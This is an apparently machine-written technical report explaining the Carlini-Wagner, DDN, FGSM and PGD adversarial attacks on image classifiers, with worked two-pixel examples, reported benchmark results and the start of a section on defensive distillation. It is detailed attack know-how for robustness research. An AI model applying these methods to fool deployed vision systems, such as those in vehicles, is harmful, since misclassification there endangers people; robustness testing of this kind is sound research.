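# Carlini-Wagner, decoupled direction and norm, and spatial transformation attacks on image classifiers

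## Adversarial examples and the two problems an attack can solve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. Most of the research concerns images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case, in which the network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels a copy with faint added noise as a gibbon, with high confidence. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs and self-driving cars that swerved into the oncoming lane.

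An attack is a procedure for making adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced an attack that searches for the smallest change in pixel values that produces an error. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, has the same aim but needs far fewer steps. Spatial attacks move pixels instead of changing their values. The main example comes from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. None of the three attacks fixes in advance how much the pixel values may change, unlike another family of attacks whose standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD).

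### A classifier as the attacker sees it

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A grey picture of h by w pixels supplies hw of them and a colour picture 3hw, each between 0 and 1. From this list x the network computes one score per class, and these scores are the logits, Z(x)₁, Z(x)₂ and so on. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

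The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. The logit lead is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The label is therefore correct when the lead is positive and wrong when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie.

A made-up classifier, small enough for pencil and paper, makes this concrete. Its images have two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), there are two classes, and the lead of the correct class is

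g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5

The image under attack is x = (0.5, 0.5). Its lead is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1, which softmax over the two classes converts into a probability of about 0.73 for the correct class.

Attackers also need to measure how badly the classifier does on an image, and they usually use the cross-entropy loss from training. This loss, L(x, y), is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class y. It is near zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. For the two-pixel image it is about 0.31.

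Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, using gradients that give the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input instead. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry per pixel and takes little compute to calculate with the same backpropagation routine used in training. At (0.5, 0.5), it is roughly (−0.81, −1.08), so slightly darkening either pixel raises the loss, and darkening the second raises it about a third more than darkening the first by the same amount.

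Computing that gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the network's architecture and weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only observe outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as realistic because an attacker without such access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the real target. Researchers say that an adversarial example transfers when it also works on a second model.

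Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label t. Targeted attacks are harder because the nearest wrong class may not be t, and how much harder depends on t. For that reason, Carlini and Wagner report their targeted results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. They regard an untargeted attack as a shortcut for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. With only two classes, as in the two-pixel example, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

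### The size of a change

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the altered image is x + δ. Three norms are in common use for its size:

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry.

In a four-pixel image, the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.4. Changing 100 pixels of a larger image by 0.05 each also gives an L2 norm of 0.5, but the L0 norm is 100 and the L∞ norm is 0.05. A viewer would probably notice two blots in the first case and very little in the second, even though the L2 norms are equal.

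Nobody in this literature claims that these norms match human perception. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best and leave a better measure to future work. Xiao and colleagues give the most telling counterexample, which is that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel produces a large L2 distance from the original, yet a person sees the same picture. Their spatial attack starts from this observation.

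### Smallest change or largest loss

There are two ways to turn "a small change that causes an error" into a mathematical problem. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares over a hundred attack implementations, sort gradient-based attacks by which of the two they solve. A minimum-norm attack solves this one:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to argmaxᵢ Z(x + δ)ᵢ ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

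In words: find the smallest perturbation that makes the top-scoring class a wrong one. A targeted version replaces "≠ y" with "= t". A fixed-budget attack, also called a bounded attack, starts from a limit ε on the size of the perturbation, its budget, and solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The last condition, which is the same in both problems, keeps the result a valid image by limiting each pixel to the range from black to white. Rony and colleagues write the second problem as minimising the probability of the correct class, which is equivalent because cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of that probability.

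A solution to the minimum-norm problem must cause misclassification, while a solution to the fixed-budget problem is only intended to. The first problem yields a distance and the second a loss, so researchers usually summarise minimum-norm attacks by the mean or median size of their perturbations and fixed-budget attacks by their success rate at a chosen ε. Cinà and colleagues reasonably complain that these figures cannot be compared directly.

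The fixed-budget problem is easier to work with. As Rony and colleagues explain, both its conditions concern δ alone, so an attack can take a step in any direction and then pull the result back into range. The first problem has a condition on the network's prediction, and no simple operation moves an image to the nearest point that the network misclassifies.

For a linear classifier, though, even the first problem has an exact answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use it as the building block of an attack that treats a network as linear near the current image, jumps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. If w is the vector of weights, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

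δ = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the two-pixel example, w = (3, 4) has length 5 and the lead at x is 1, so δ = −(3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16). Adding δ moves the image to (0.38, 0.34), where the lead is 1.14 + 1.36 − 2.5 = 0. The boundary therefore lies at L2 distance 1/5 = 0.2 from the image, which is the length of δ.

Like minimal L2 perturbations in general, this one meets the boundary at a right angle, and any shortened copy of it fails to fool the classifier. Half of δ, for example, leaves a lead of 0.5. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses these two properties to check whether an attack has found the minimum. The full δ only produces a tie, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen their final perturbation by 2 per cent. Here that gives a lead of −0.02, so the classifier assigns the wrong label.

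Which change is "smallest" depends on the norm, even with two pixels. Under L∞, the smallest change darkens both pixels equally, by 1/7 (about 0.143). Under L0, changing one pixel is enough, for example by darkening the second from 0.5 to just below 0.25. These changes have L2 lengths of about 0.202 and 0.25, and neither is the smallest under L2.

### One gradient step, or many

The simplest fixed-budget attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

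x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The rule comes from treating the loss as linear around x. Under that approximation, the change that increases the loss most within an L∞ budget shifts every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. A targeted attack steps against the gradient of the loss for class t, to lower that loss. For an L2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. In all cases, it clips the perturbed image to [0, 1].

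Goodfellow and colleagues also use this linear picture to explain why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, a sign step moves the output by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. In the two-pixel example, the lead falls by only 7ε. Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so tiny changes can add up over about 268,000 inputs.

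Their tests fit the explanation, at least for early models. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% on a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% on a deeper "maxout" network. This ε is a quarter of the whole brightness range, so the changes are visible, but people can still read the digits. A single step is less reliable when the loss is curved, because the gradient at x gives little information about the loss further away. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get FGSM to fool the classifier on every image, even with a very large ε.

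PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. With step size α, the update is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here Π is projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to [0, 1]. Suppose ε is 0.1, α is 0.04, and the attack starts from the original two-pixel image. The first two steps reach (0.46, 0.46) and (0.42, 0.42). The third would reach (0.38, 0.38), which is outside the budget, so projection returns it to (0.4, 0.4), and later steps end at the same point. FGSM with the same budget reaches that point in one step. The loss there is about 0.55, up from 0.31, and no perturbation within the budget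 can raise it further. Both attacks have therefore solved their problem, but the classifier still gives the right label because its lead is still 0.3.

No one can be sure that PGD has found the worst point within the budget on a real network. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points within an L∞ budget. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no other method relying only on gradients will do much better. They concede that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

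### "Fully adversarial" as a working term

In this report, a set of attack outputs is "fully adversarial" if the attacked model misclassifies every image in it. This is a working definition, not a standard one. In online learning theory, where examples arrive one at a time, the term instead describes a problem in which the environment may draw each query from any distribution, as in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025).

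Researchers use such sets without naming them. *SpectralDefense* (2021), a study of how to detect attacked images, ran several attacks and, for each one, kept only the images on which it succeeded. On CIFAR-10, most of the attacks fooled the network on every image, while FGSM fooled it on 95.9%. Removing the failures made the FGSM set fully adversarial as well. The term therefore describes a set of images together with a model, and an attack may produce such a set directly or only after its failures are removed.

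Carlini-Wagner, DDN and the spatial attack of Xiao and colleagues mostly don't need to be sorted this way, but they differ in what they keep small. The spatial attack uses a flow field, which gives each pixel a displacement vector pointing to the location in the original image from which the pixel takes its value.

| Attack | What it minimises | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (L2 version) | The squared L2 norm of δ, plus a weighted penalty that falls as the wrong class gains on the others | The final size of δ, the number of pixels changed, the largest single change |
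| DDN | The L2 norm of δ, which it shrinks after each success and enlarges after each failure | The same quantities; it has no penalty weight to set |
| Spatial (flow field) | A misclassification penalty, plus a weighted sum of the differences between neighbouring displacement vectors | The L0, L2 and L∞ size of the pixel change, and how far pixels travel if their neighbours travel with them |

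## How the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is built

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were the first to notice that tiny changes can make an image classifier fail. Their 2013 paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the earliest minimum-norm attack on neural networks, which looks for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that produces a chosen wrong label. Three years later, Carlini and Wagner reformulated the problem so that gradient descent solves it much better.

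### From a condition to a penalty

The condition on the label makes this problem hard. A gradient method calculates which small change to the pixels would help most, but almost any small change leaves the label unchanged, so the label's gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty, a term that is large when the network is far from giving the target label t:

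minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + L(x′, t) subject to x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here x′ is the altered image and L(x′, t) is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. The loss, unlike the label, changes smoothly with the pixels. The constant c sets the weight of distance relative to misclassification. If c is too large, the solution stays close to the original and keeps the correct label, so the attack has to solve the problem for several values of c and keep the closest image that is classified as the target. The result is approximate because a neural network's loss is not convex. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), this procedure would give the exact minimum.

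Their solver was L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The version they used also keeps each pixel within its limits. Goodfellow and colleagues say it found adversarial examples reliably but needed too much computation at the time to run inside a training loop.

### The objective and the logit loss

Carlini and Wagner begin more generally. They look for a function f that is zero or negative when the network gives the label t and positive otherwise. The condition on the label then becomes f(x + δ) ≤ 0, and the penalty version is

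minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The penalty weight c now multiplies the misclassification term instead of the distance, so a large c has the opposite effect to a large c in the L-BFGS attack. Carlini and Wagner call the two versions equivalent in the sense that, for some c, they have the same best solution. Gradient descent may stop at a worse solution, which this equivalence does not cover.

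Many functions meet the requirement for f. After a comparison of seven, they settled on

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the correct class has a logit of 5, the target 2 and a third class 3, the difference is 3. Lowering the correct class's logit to 1 would not make the classifier choose the target, because the third class's logit would still be higher by 1.

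The outer maximum sets the point at which the penalty stops falling. With the confidence parameter κ at 0, f reaches 0 when the target's logit equals the highest other logit. Raising the target's logit further leaves f at 0, so only the distance matters from then on. With κ at 10, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 10 higher than any other. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that images made with κ = 0 are fragile, since any slight change may restore the correct label. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 when they want the closest adversarial example, and larger values when they want one that also fools other models.

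Because f uses logits, Carlini and Wagner ask users for a model without the softmax in the instructions for their attack code, *nn robust attacks*. The L0 and L∞ versions of the attack use the same f but limit the change in other ways.

### What the penalty weight does

The two-pixel example shows how c works. If the attack moves the image a distance s straight towards the boundary, the lead falls from 1 to 1 − 5s. With only two classes and κ = 0, the attack has to

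minimise s² + c · max(1 − 5s, 0)

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2s − 5c, so the expression stops falling at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, that happens at s = 0.1, where the image is halfway to the boundary, its lead is 0.5 and the label is still correct. Every c below 0.08 fails in the same way, because the distance term starts to grow faster than the lead term shrinks before the image reaches the boundary.

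At c = 0.08 the minimum reaches the boundary at s = 0.2, and it stays there for every larger c. The penalty is zero past the boundary, so going further only adds distance.

A confidence parameter κ moves the minimum outwards to s = (1 + κ)/5 if c is at least 0.08(1 + κ). With κ = 1, c must be at least 0.16, and the attack ends at s = 0.4, twice as far as before. The wrong class then leads by 1, as the correct class did at the start.

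### Why a large weight still hurts on real networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked their MNIST network with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the adversarial examples were further from the originals, so a very large c is a poor choice.

Their explanation is that a large c makes the first steps greedy, following whichever direction lowers f most easily and nearly ignoring distance. This does no harm on a linear classifier, since that direction leads straight to the nearest point of the boundary. A real network's boundary is curved, so the same direction may meet it much further away.

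Once the image has crossed the boundary, f is flat and only the distance term has a gradient. Minimizing that term moves the image straight back toward the original, so the first steps have a lasting influence on where the search meets the boundary again. Later steps can move the image along the boundary to a closer point, but they can also get stuck in a local minimum.

Large weights also make it harder to take steps of a sensible size, even in the two-pixel example. With c = 100, the slope at the start is −500, so plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 first jumps to s = 0.5, far past the boundary. The distance term then takes about 460 steps to bring the image back to 0.2, and the next step after it crosses the boundary moves it out to about 0.7. With c = 0.1, the first step covers only 0.0005, and the image approaches the boundary gradually.

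Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend the smallest c that still produces the target label. With this c, gradient descent reduces the distance and the penalty at the same time. The rule gave a distance within 5% of the distance from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

### Searching for the weight

The right c differs from image to image, so the attack searches for it. Carlini's (2016) code, in *l2_attack.py*, starts at c = 0.001 and runs 10,000 steps of gradient descent. If no step produces an adversarial example, it multiplies c by 10 and starts again from the original image. After the first success it switches to binary search, trying the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked.

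For the two-pixel image, the code would try 0.001 and 0.01, which fail, and then 0.1, which works. If each run found its exact minimum and a tie counted as an error, the next weights would be 0.055, 0.0775, 0.08875, 0.083125, 0.0803 and 0.0789. After nine rounds in total, the default number, the search would have narrowed the range containing the threshold of 0.08 to between 0.0789 and 0.0803.

After every step, the code checks the label and stores the closest misclassified image found so far in any round, not just the round with the final c. With κ above 0, an image only counts if the wrong class leads by the required margin. If no step in any round succeeds, the code returns an array of zeros, which is a plain grey picture in its pixel scale. Users should therefore check the labels of the returned images.

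Nine rounds of 10,000 steps require 90,000 gradient calculations for one image and one target. Rony and colleagues consider the method's iteration count impractical for training a network against such attacks. Software libraries often use fewer iterations. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* lists defaults of five rounds of 1,000 steps, starting from c = 0.01. That is about an eighteenth of the work, so "Carlini-Wagner" results in two papers may come from searches of very different thoroughness.

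### Keeping the pixels valid

Every pixel must still lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use optimisers that have no built-in support for such limits, so they compared three ways of handling the constraint.

Projected descent takes an ordinary gradient descent step and then clips every pixel back into range, as PGD does, but without limiting the size of the perturbation. Clipping can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, which carry over part of their earlier steps, because it changes the image without adjusting the momentum to match.

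Clipped descent lets the variables go out of range and clips them only when it computes the penalty. If a variable drifts up to 1.3, for example, the network receives a pixel value of 1, and slightly lowering the variable doesn't change the network's output. The penalty's gradient with respect to that variable is then zero, which gives gradient descent no signal that a lower value might help.

The method they adopted is a change of variables. Instead of the pixels, the attack searches over unrestricted numbers vᵢ and computes each pixel as

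x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. A v of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a v of 1 gives about 0.88 and a v of 3 gives about 0.998. The complete L2 attack is then

minimise over v: ‖½(tanh(v) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f( ½(tanh(v) + 1) )

This problem has no constraints left, so any gradient-based optimiser can work on it. However, the substitution makes pixels near black or white less sensitive to changes in v. A small change in v moves the pixel by 2x′(1 − x′) times as much, which is half the change for a mid-grey pixel but only about 2% of it for a pixel at 0.99. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite v, so the code shrinks the pixel range very slightly before converting the image. This matters for MNIST, where most of each picture is black background.

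Carlini and Wagner tried three optimisers, namely plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step for each variable to the size of its recent gradients. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam found them much faster. In 92% of cases it came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 of its 10,000 steps.

### Seven losses compared

To choose f, Carlini and Wagner tested every combination of seven losses and the three box methods on 1,000 random MNIST instances, with 20 rounds of binary search over c for each. Their network had four convolutional layers and classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. The results for the change of variables are below, with the mean L2 distance first and the success rate second.

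| Loss | What it measures | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy for the target class | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
| f2 | How far the target's probability trails the highest other one, never below 0 | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| f3 | A smoothed version of f2 | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
| f4 | How far the target's probability is below 0.5, never below 0 | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
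| f5 | Another logarithmic function of the target's probability | 1.97, 100% | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
| f6 | How far the target's logit trails the highest other one, never below 0 | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
| f7 | A smoothed version of f6 | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

The best-performing loss, f6, is the final loss with κ = 0. Against random target classes, it produced adversarial examples about 20% closer to the original images than cross-entropy did, and both losses succeeded every time.

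The mean distances include only successful attacks, which flatters f2. Its mean of 3.22 is still lower, but it succeeded on just 44% of the instances, presumably the easier ones. Its mean even falls as the target gets harder, because fewer difficult cases enter the average. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but that is true only among the losses that always succeeded. An attacker who needs an adversarial example for every image would do much worse with f2, f3 or f4 than with cross-entropy.

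The distances are also hard to compare with the paper's later results, where the same kind of attack on MNIST has a mean distance of 1.76 against a random target. The comparison of losses may have recorded squared distances, since the square of 1.76 is 3.1, but the paper doesn't say so.

The choice of box method mattered less, at least for the good losses. With f6 and a random target, the mean distance was 3.41 for projected descent, 3.47 for the change of variables, which Carlini and Wagner adopted, and 4.11 for clipped descent. The box method made a large difference for f2, a poor loss. With projected descent, f2 succeeded on 74% of instances instead of 44%, but at a mean distance of 15.06.

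### Why probabilities and cross-entropy do worse

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by what happens along the straight line between an image and its adversarial example. They followed this line for the first 1,000 test images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

Softmax turns a steady rise in the target's logit into an S-shaped rise in its probability. With two classes, when the correct class leads by 10 logits, raising the target's logit by 1 raises its probability by less than 0.0001. At the decision boundary, the probability rises at a rate of 0.25 per logit. A loss based on probability therefore has a tiny gradient at the original image and a much larger one near the boundary.

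No single value of c suits both the original image and the closest adversarial example. If the attack measures distance without squaring it, a small move increases the distance term by the length of the move, so a first move is worthwhile only if c times the gradient is greater than 1. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, around the original image, so c has to be about a million. At the closest adversarial example the gradient is 2⁻¹, and a c just above 2 would be enough. Setting c to a million therefore makes the distance term negligible once the image starts to move, and the search becomes greedy as described above. When they let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, its average value for f4 was indeed 10⁶.

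The logit loss avoids this because it falls at a nearly constant rate all the way to the boundary, so one value of c can balance the distance and the penalty throughout the search.

Carlini and Wagner work out this argument for f4 and say that it is similar for cross-entropy. It does hold for the cross-entropy of the correct class, which an untargeted attack tries to raise. With only two classes and the correct class ahead by g logits, that loss changes at a rate of 1/(1 + eᵍ) per logit, which is tiny when the network is confident. But f1 uses the cross-entropy of the target class, which here is log(1 + eᵍ). Its rate of change is close to 1 when the network is confident and falls to 0.5 at the boundary, so a tiny starting gradient can't explain f1's larger distances, at least in this simple case.

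The two-pixel example shows another weakness of f1. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so moving farther keeps lowering the loss even after the label has changed. With f1, the attack minimises s² + c · log(1 + e^(1−5s)). When c = 0.16 the minimum is at the boundary, where s = 0.2, but when c = 1 it is at about 0.485, more than twice as far out. With the logit loss f6, the minimum is still at 0.2 when c = 1. Cross-entropy therefore needs a precise value of c, while f6 tolerates one that is too large, at least when the classifier is linear. This may not fully explain why f1 does worse than f6 either, since f5 is also a logarithmic function of the target's probability and did nearly as well as f6. The paper's formulas for f1 and f5 appear to contain sign errors, which makes it difficult to tell exactly how the two differ.

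### Starting points and rounding

Even with a good loss and a good c, gradient descent can end in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner reduce that risk by running it from several random starting points near the original image. They draw these points from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, so the ball shrinks as the attack finds closer examples. The code in *l2_attack.py* instead starts every round from the original image.

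The attack treats a pixel as any number between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file allows only 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner therefore solve the continuous problem first and, as a last step, round each pixel to the nearest level.

Rounding can undo an attack that has only just succeeded. In the two-pixel example, the point on the boundary is (0.38, 0.34), or 96.9 and 86.7 in brightness levels. Rounding to 97 and 87 makes the lead 0.006, so the classifier gives the correct label again. Lowering the first pixel by one more level, to 96, changes the lead to −0.006, so the classifier is wrong again, at a distance of 0.201 instead of 0.2.

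Carlini and Wagner repair the damage from rounding with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time until the attack is as good as it was before rounding. The search never failed in their tests. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding, which rarely matters when perturbations are large. FGSM with ε = 0.1, for example, moves each pixel by about 25 levels. Minimal perturbations are far smaller. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over the roughly 268,000 inputs of Inception v3, changes each of them by less than half a level, so simple rounding would erase it. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fools the network.

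## What the Carlini-Wagner attacks achieved and the defence they broke

Carlini and Wagner built three attacks, one each for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. They needed the L0 and L∞ versions to test defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network, because its inventors had argued that it was secure under those two norms.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so it changes in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient for gradient descent. The L0 attack instead eliminates pixels one at a time. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. For each pixel, it then multiplies the change by the gradient of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the pixel contributed to the misclassification. It freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails,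 then returns the last successful image.

In the two-pixel example, the L2 attack changes the pixels by −0.12 and −0.16, and the lead falls by 3 and 4 per unit of darkening. The first pixel therefore accounts for 0.36 of the drop in the lead and the second for 0.64. The attack freezes the first pixel, which contributes less, so the second must go down to 0.25 on its own. Freezing the second pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the attack ends with one altered pixel.

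Carlini and Wagner found that the simpler rule of freezing whichever pixel changed least gave an L0 distance about 1.5 times as large as their own rule did. Their rule is greedy, and they concede that a smaller set of pixels may exist. To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution. The penalty weight c starts at 0.0001 and doubles until the attack works.

The L∞ norm has a different problem, because the second term of the obvious objective, c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞, depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The norm penalises only the first change, so the second can still grow, and after one step the first may be at 0.499 and the second at 0.501. The next step reverses the roles, and gradient descent oscillates without making progress. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) describes a similar zigzag when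 the L2 attack is used on networks with a "tropical" layer, where each step lowers the largest of several terms and lets the others rise again.

Carlini and Wagner's solution is to penalise every large change at once:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The attack penalises only changes larger than the threshold τ. It starts with τ = 1, which allows any change, and multiplies τ by 0.9 each time it finds a solution with all changes below the threshold. It stops when it finds no such solution. Reaching 0.16, the average result on MNIST, takes about 17 reductions, and reaching the CIFAR-10 average of 0.013 takes about 41.

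### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained networks with the same architecture as in the distillation research. That architecture reached only 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best networks at the time reached 95%. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used the pre-trained Inception v3 network and attacked only images that it classified correctly. Trying every wrong class was too slow on ImageNet, so they estimated the easiest and hardest targets from 100 random classes.

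All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean distances for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest, in that order.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 8.5, 16, 33 | 5.9, 13, 24 | 48, 410, 5,200 |
| L2 | 1.36, 1.76, 2.60 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.51 | 0.32, 0.96, 2.22 |
| L∞ | 0.13, 0.16, 0.23 | 0.0092, 0.013, 0.019 | 0.004, 0.006, 0.01 |

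Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large its change to the image was, and several older attacks also reached 100% on the two small datasets under that rule. The success rate alone is therefore of little use for comparing the attacks. They differ in distance, which is the size of the change.

Distances on different datasets are hard to compare because the images differ in size. If the change were spread evenly over all input values, an L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST would change each value by about 16 of the 255 brightness steps. A distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 would change each by about 1.5 steps, and 0.96 on ImageNet by only half a step. Similarly, the L0 attack had to change 2% of the pixels to reach a random target on MNIST, but less than 0.5% on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner conclude that their attacks do better as the classification task gets harder. The easiest-target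 figures for CIFAR-10 make the attacks look slightly better than they are, because the network already misclassified a fifth of the images and those needed no change.

For the L2 norm, the main competitor was DeepFool, which relies on linear approximations. DeepFool can't aim at a chosen class, so the fair comparison is with the Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the easiest target class. DeepFool's mean distances were 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, against 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had believed that DeepFool came close to the minimum distance, but admitted they had no guarantee. They had also warned that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness, and DeepFool overstated the distance on CIFAR-10 by a factor of five. However, DeepFool takes far less computation. Carlini and Wagner reported that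 their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

Carlini and Wagner compared their L0 attack with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel, Jha and colleagues described in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA starts with an unchanged image and repeatedly picks the pair of pixels that best raises the target class's score while lowering the other classes' scores, then pushes both pixels to an extreme value. With a random target, the better of its two versions changed 45 pixels on MNIST and 58 on CIFAR-10, compared with 16 and 13 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner list a 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet, but they didn't run the full attack because comparing all pairs of inputs would have taken about 2³⁶ operations per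 step. Without pairs, its success rate fell sharply.

The L∞ results are less one-sided. An iterated gradient-sign attack, repeated with different budgets to find the smallest that worked, did nearly as well as the new attack in almost every case. It did better for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, with a mean distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092, so the paper's claim that its attacks are "never worse" is not quite right. Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes the pixel by one brightness step, or 0.0039. That fits the mean for the easiest target, but the means for a random target and the hardest one are about 1.5 and 2.5 steps.

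One test started from a completely black image and looked for the smallest change that made the network classify it as each digit. JSMA's inventors had run the same test, and a person could clearly recognise some of the digits in their results, but none were recognisable with the new attacks. Even without an attack, the network classified the plain black image as a 1 and a plain white one as an 8.

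### Defensive distillation

Distillation was originally a method for compressing networks. A large network labels the training images with probabilities, and a smaller network learns to reproduce them. Papernot, McDaniel, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the method to resist attacks. The defence relies on a softmax with a temperature T:

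F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. With two classes, a lead of 5 logits gives the leading class a probability of 0.993 at T = 1 but only 0.512 at T = 100. The training has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Label every training image with the probabilities this network gives at that temperature. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
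3. Train a second network, with the same architecture, on these labels at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues hoped the richer labels would stop the network from becoming overconfident on individual training images, and so make its output change more smoothly around those images.

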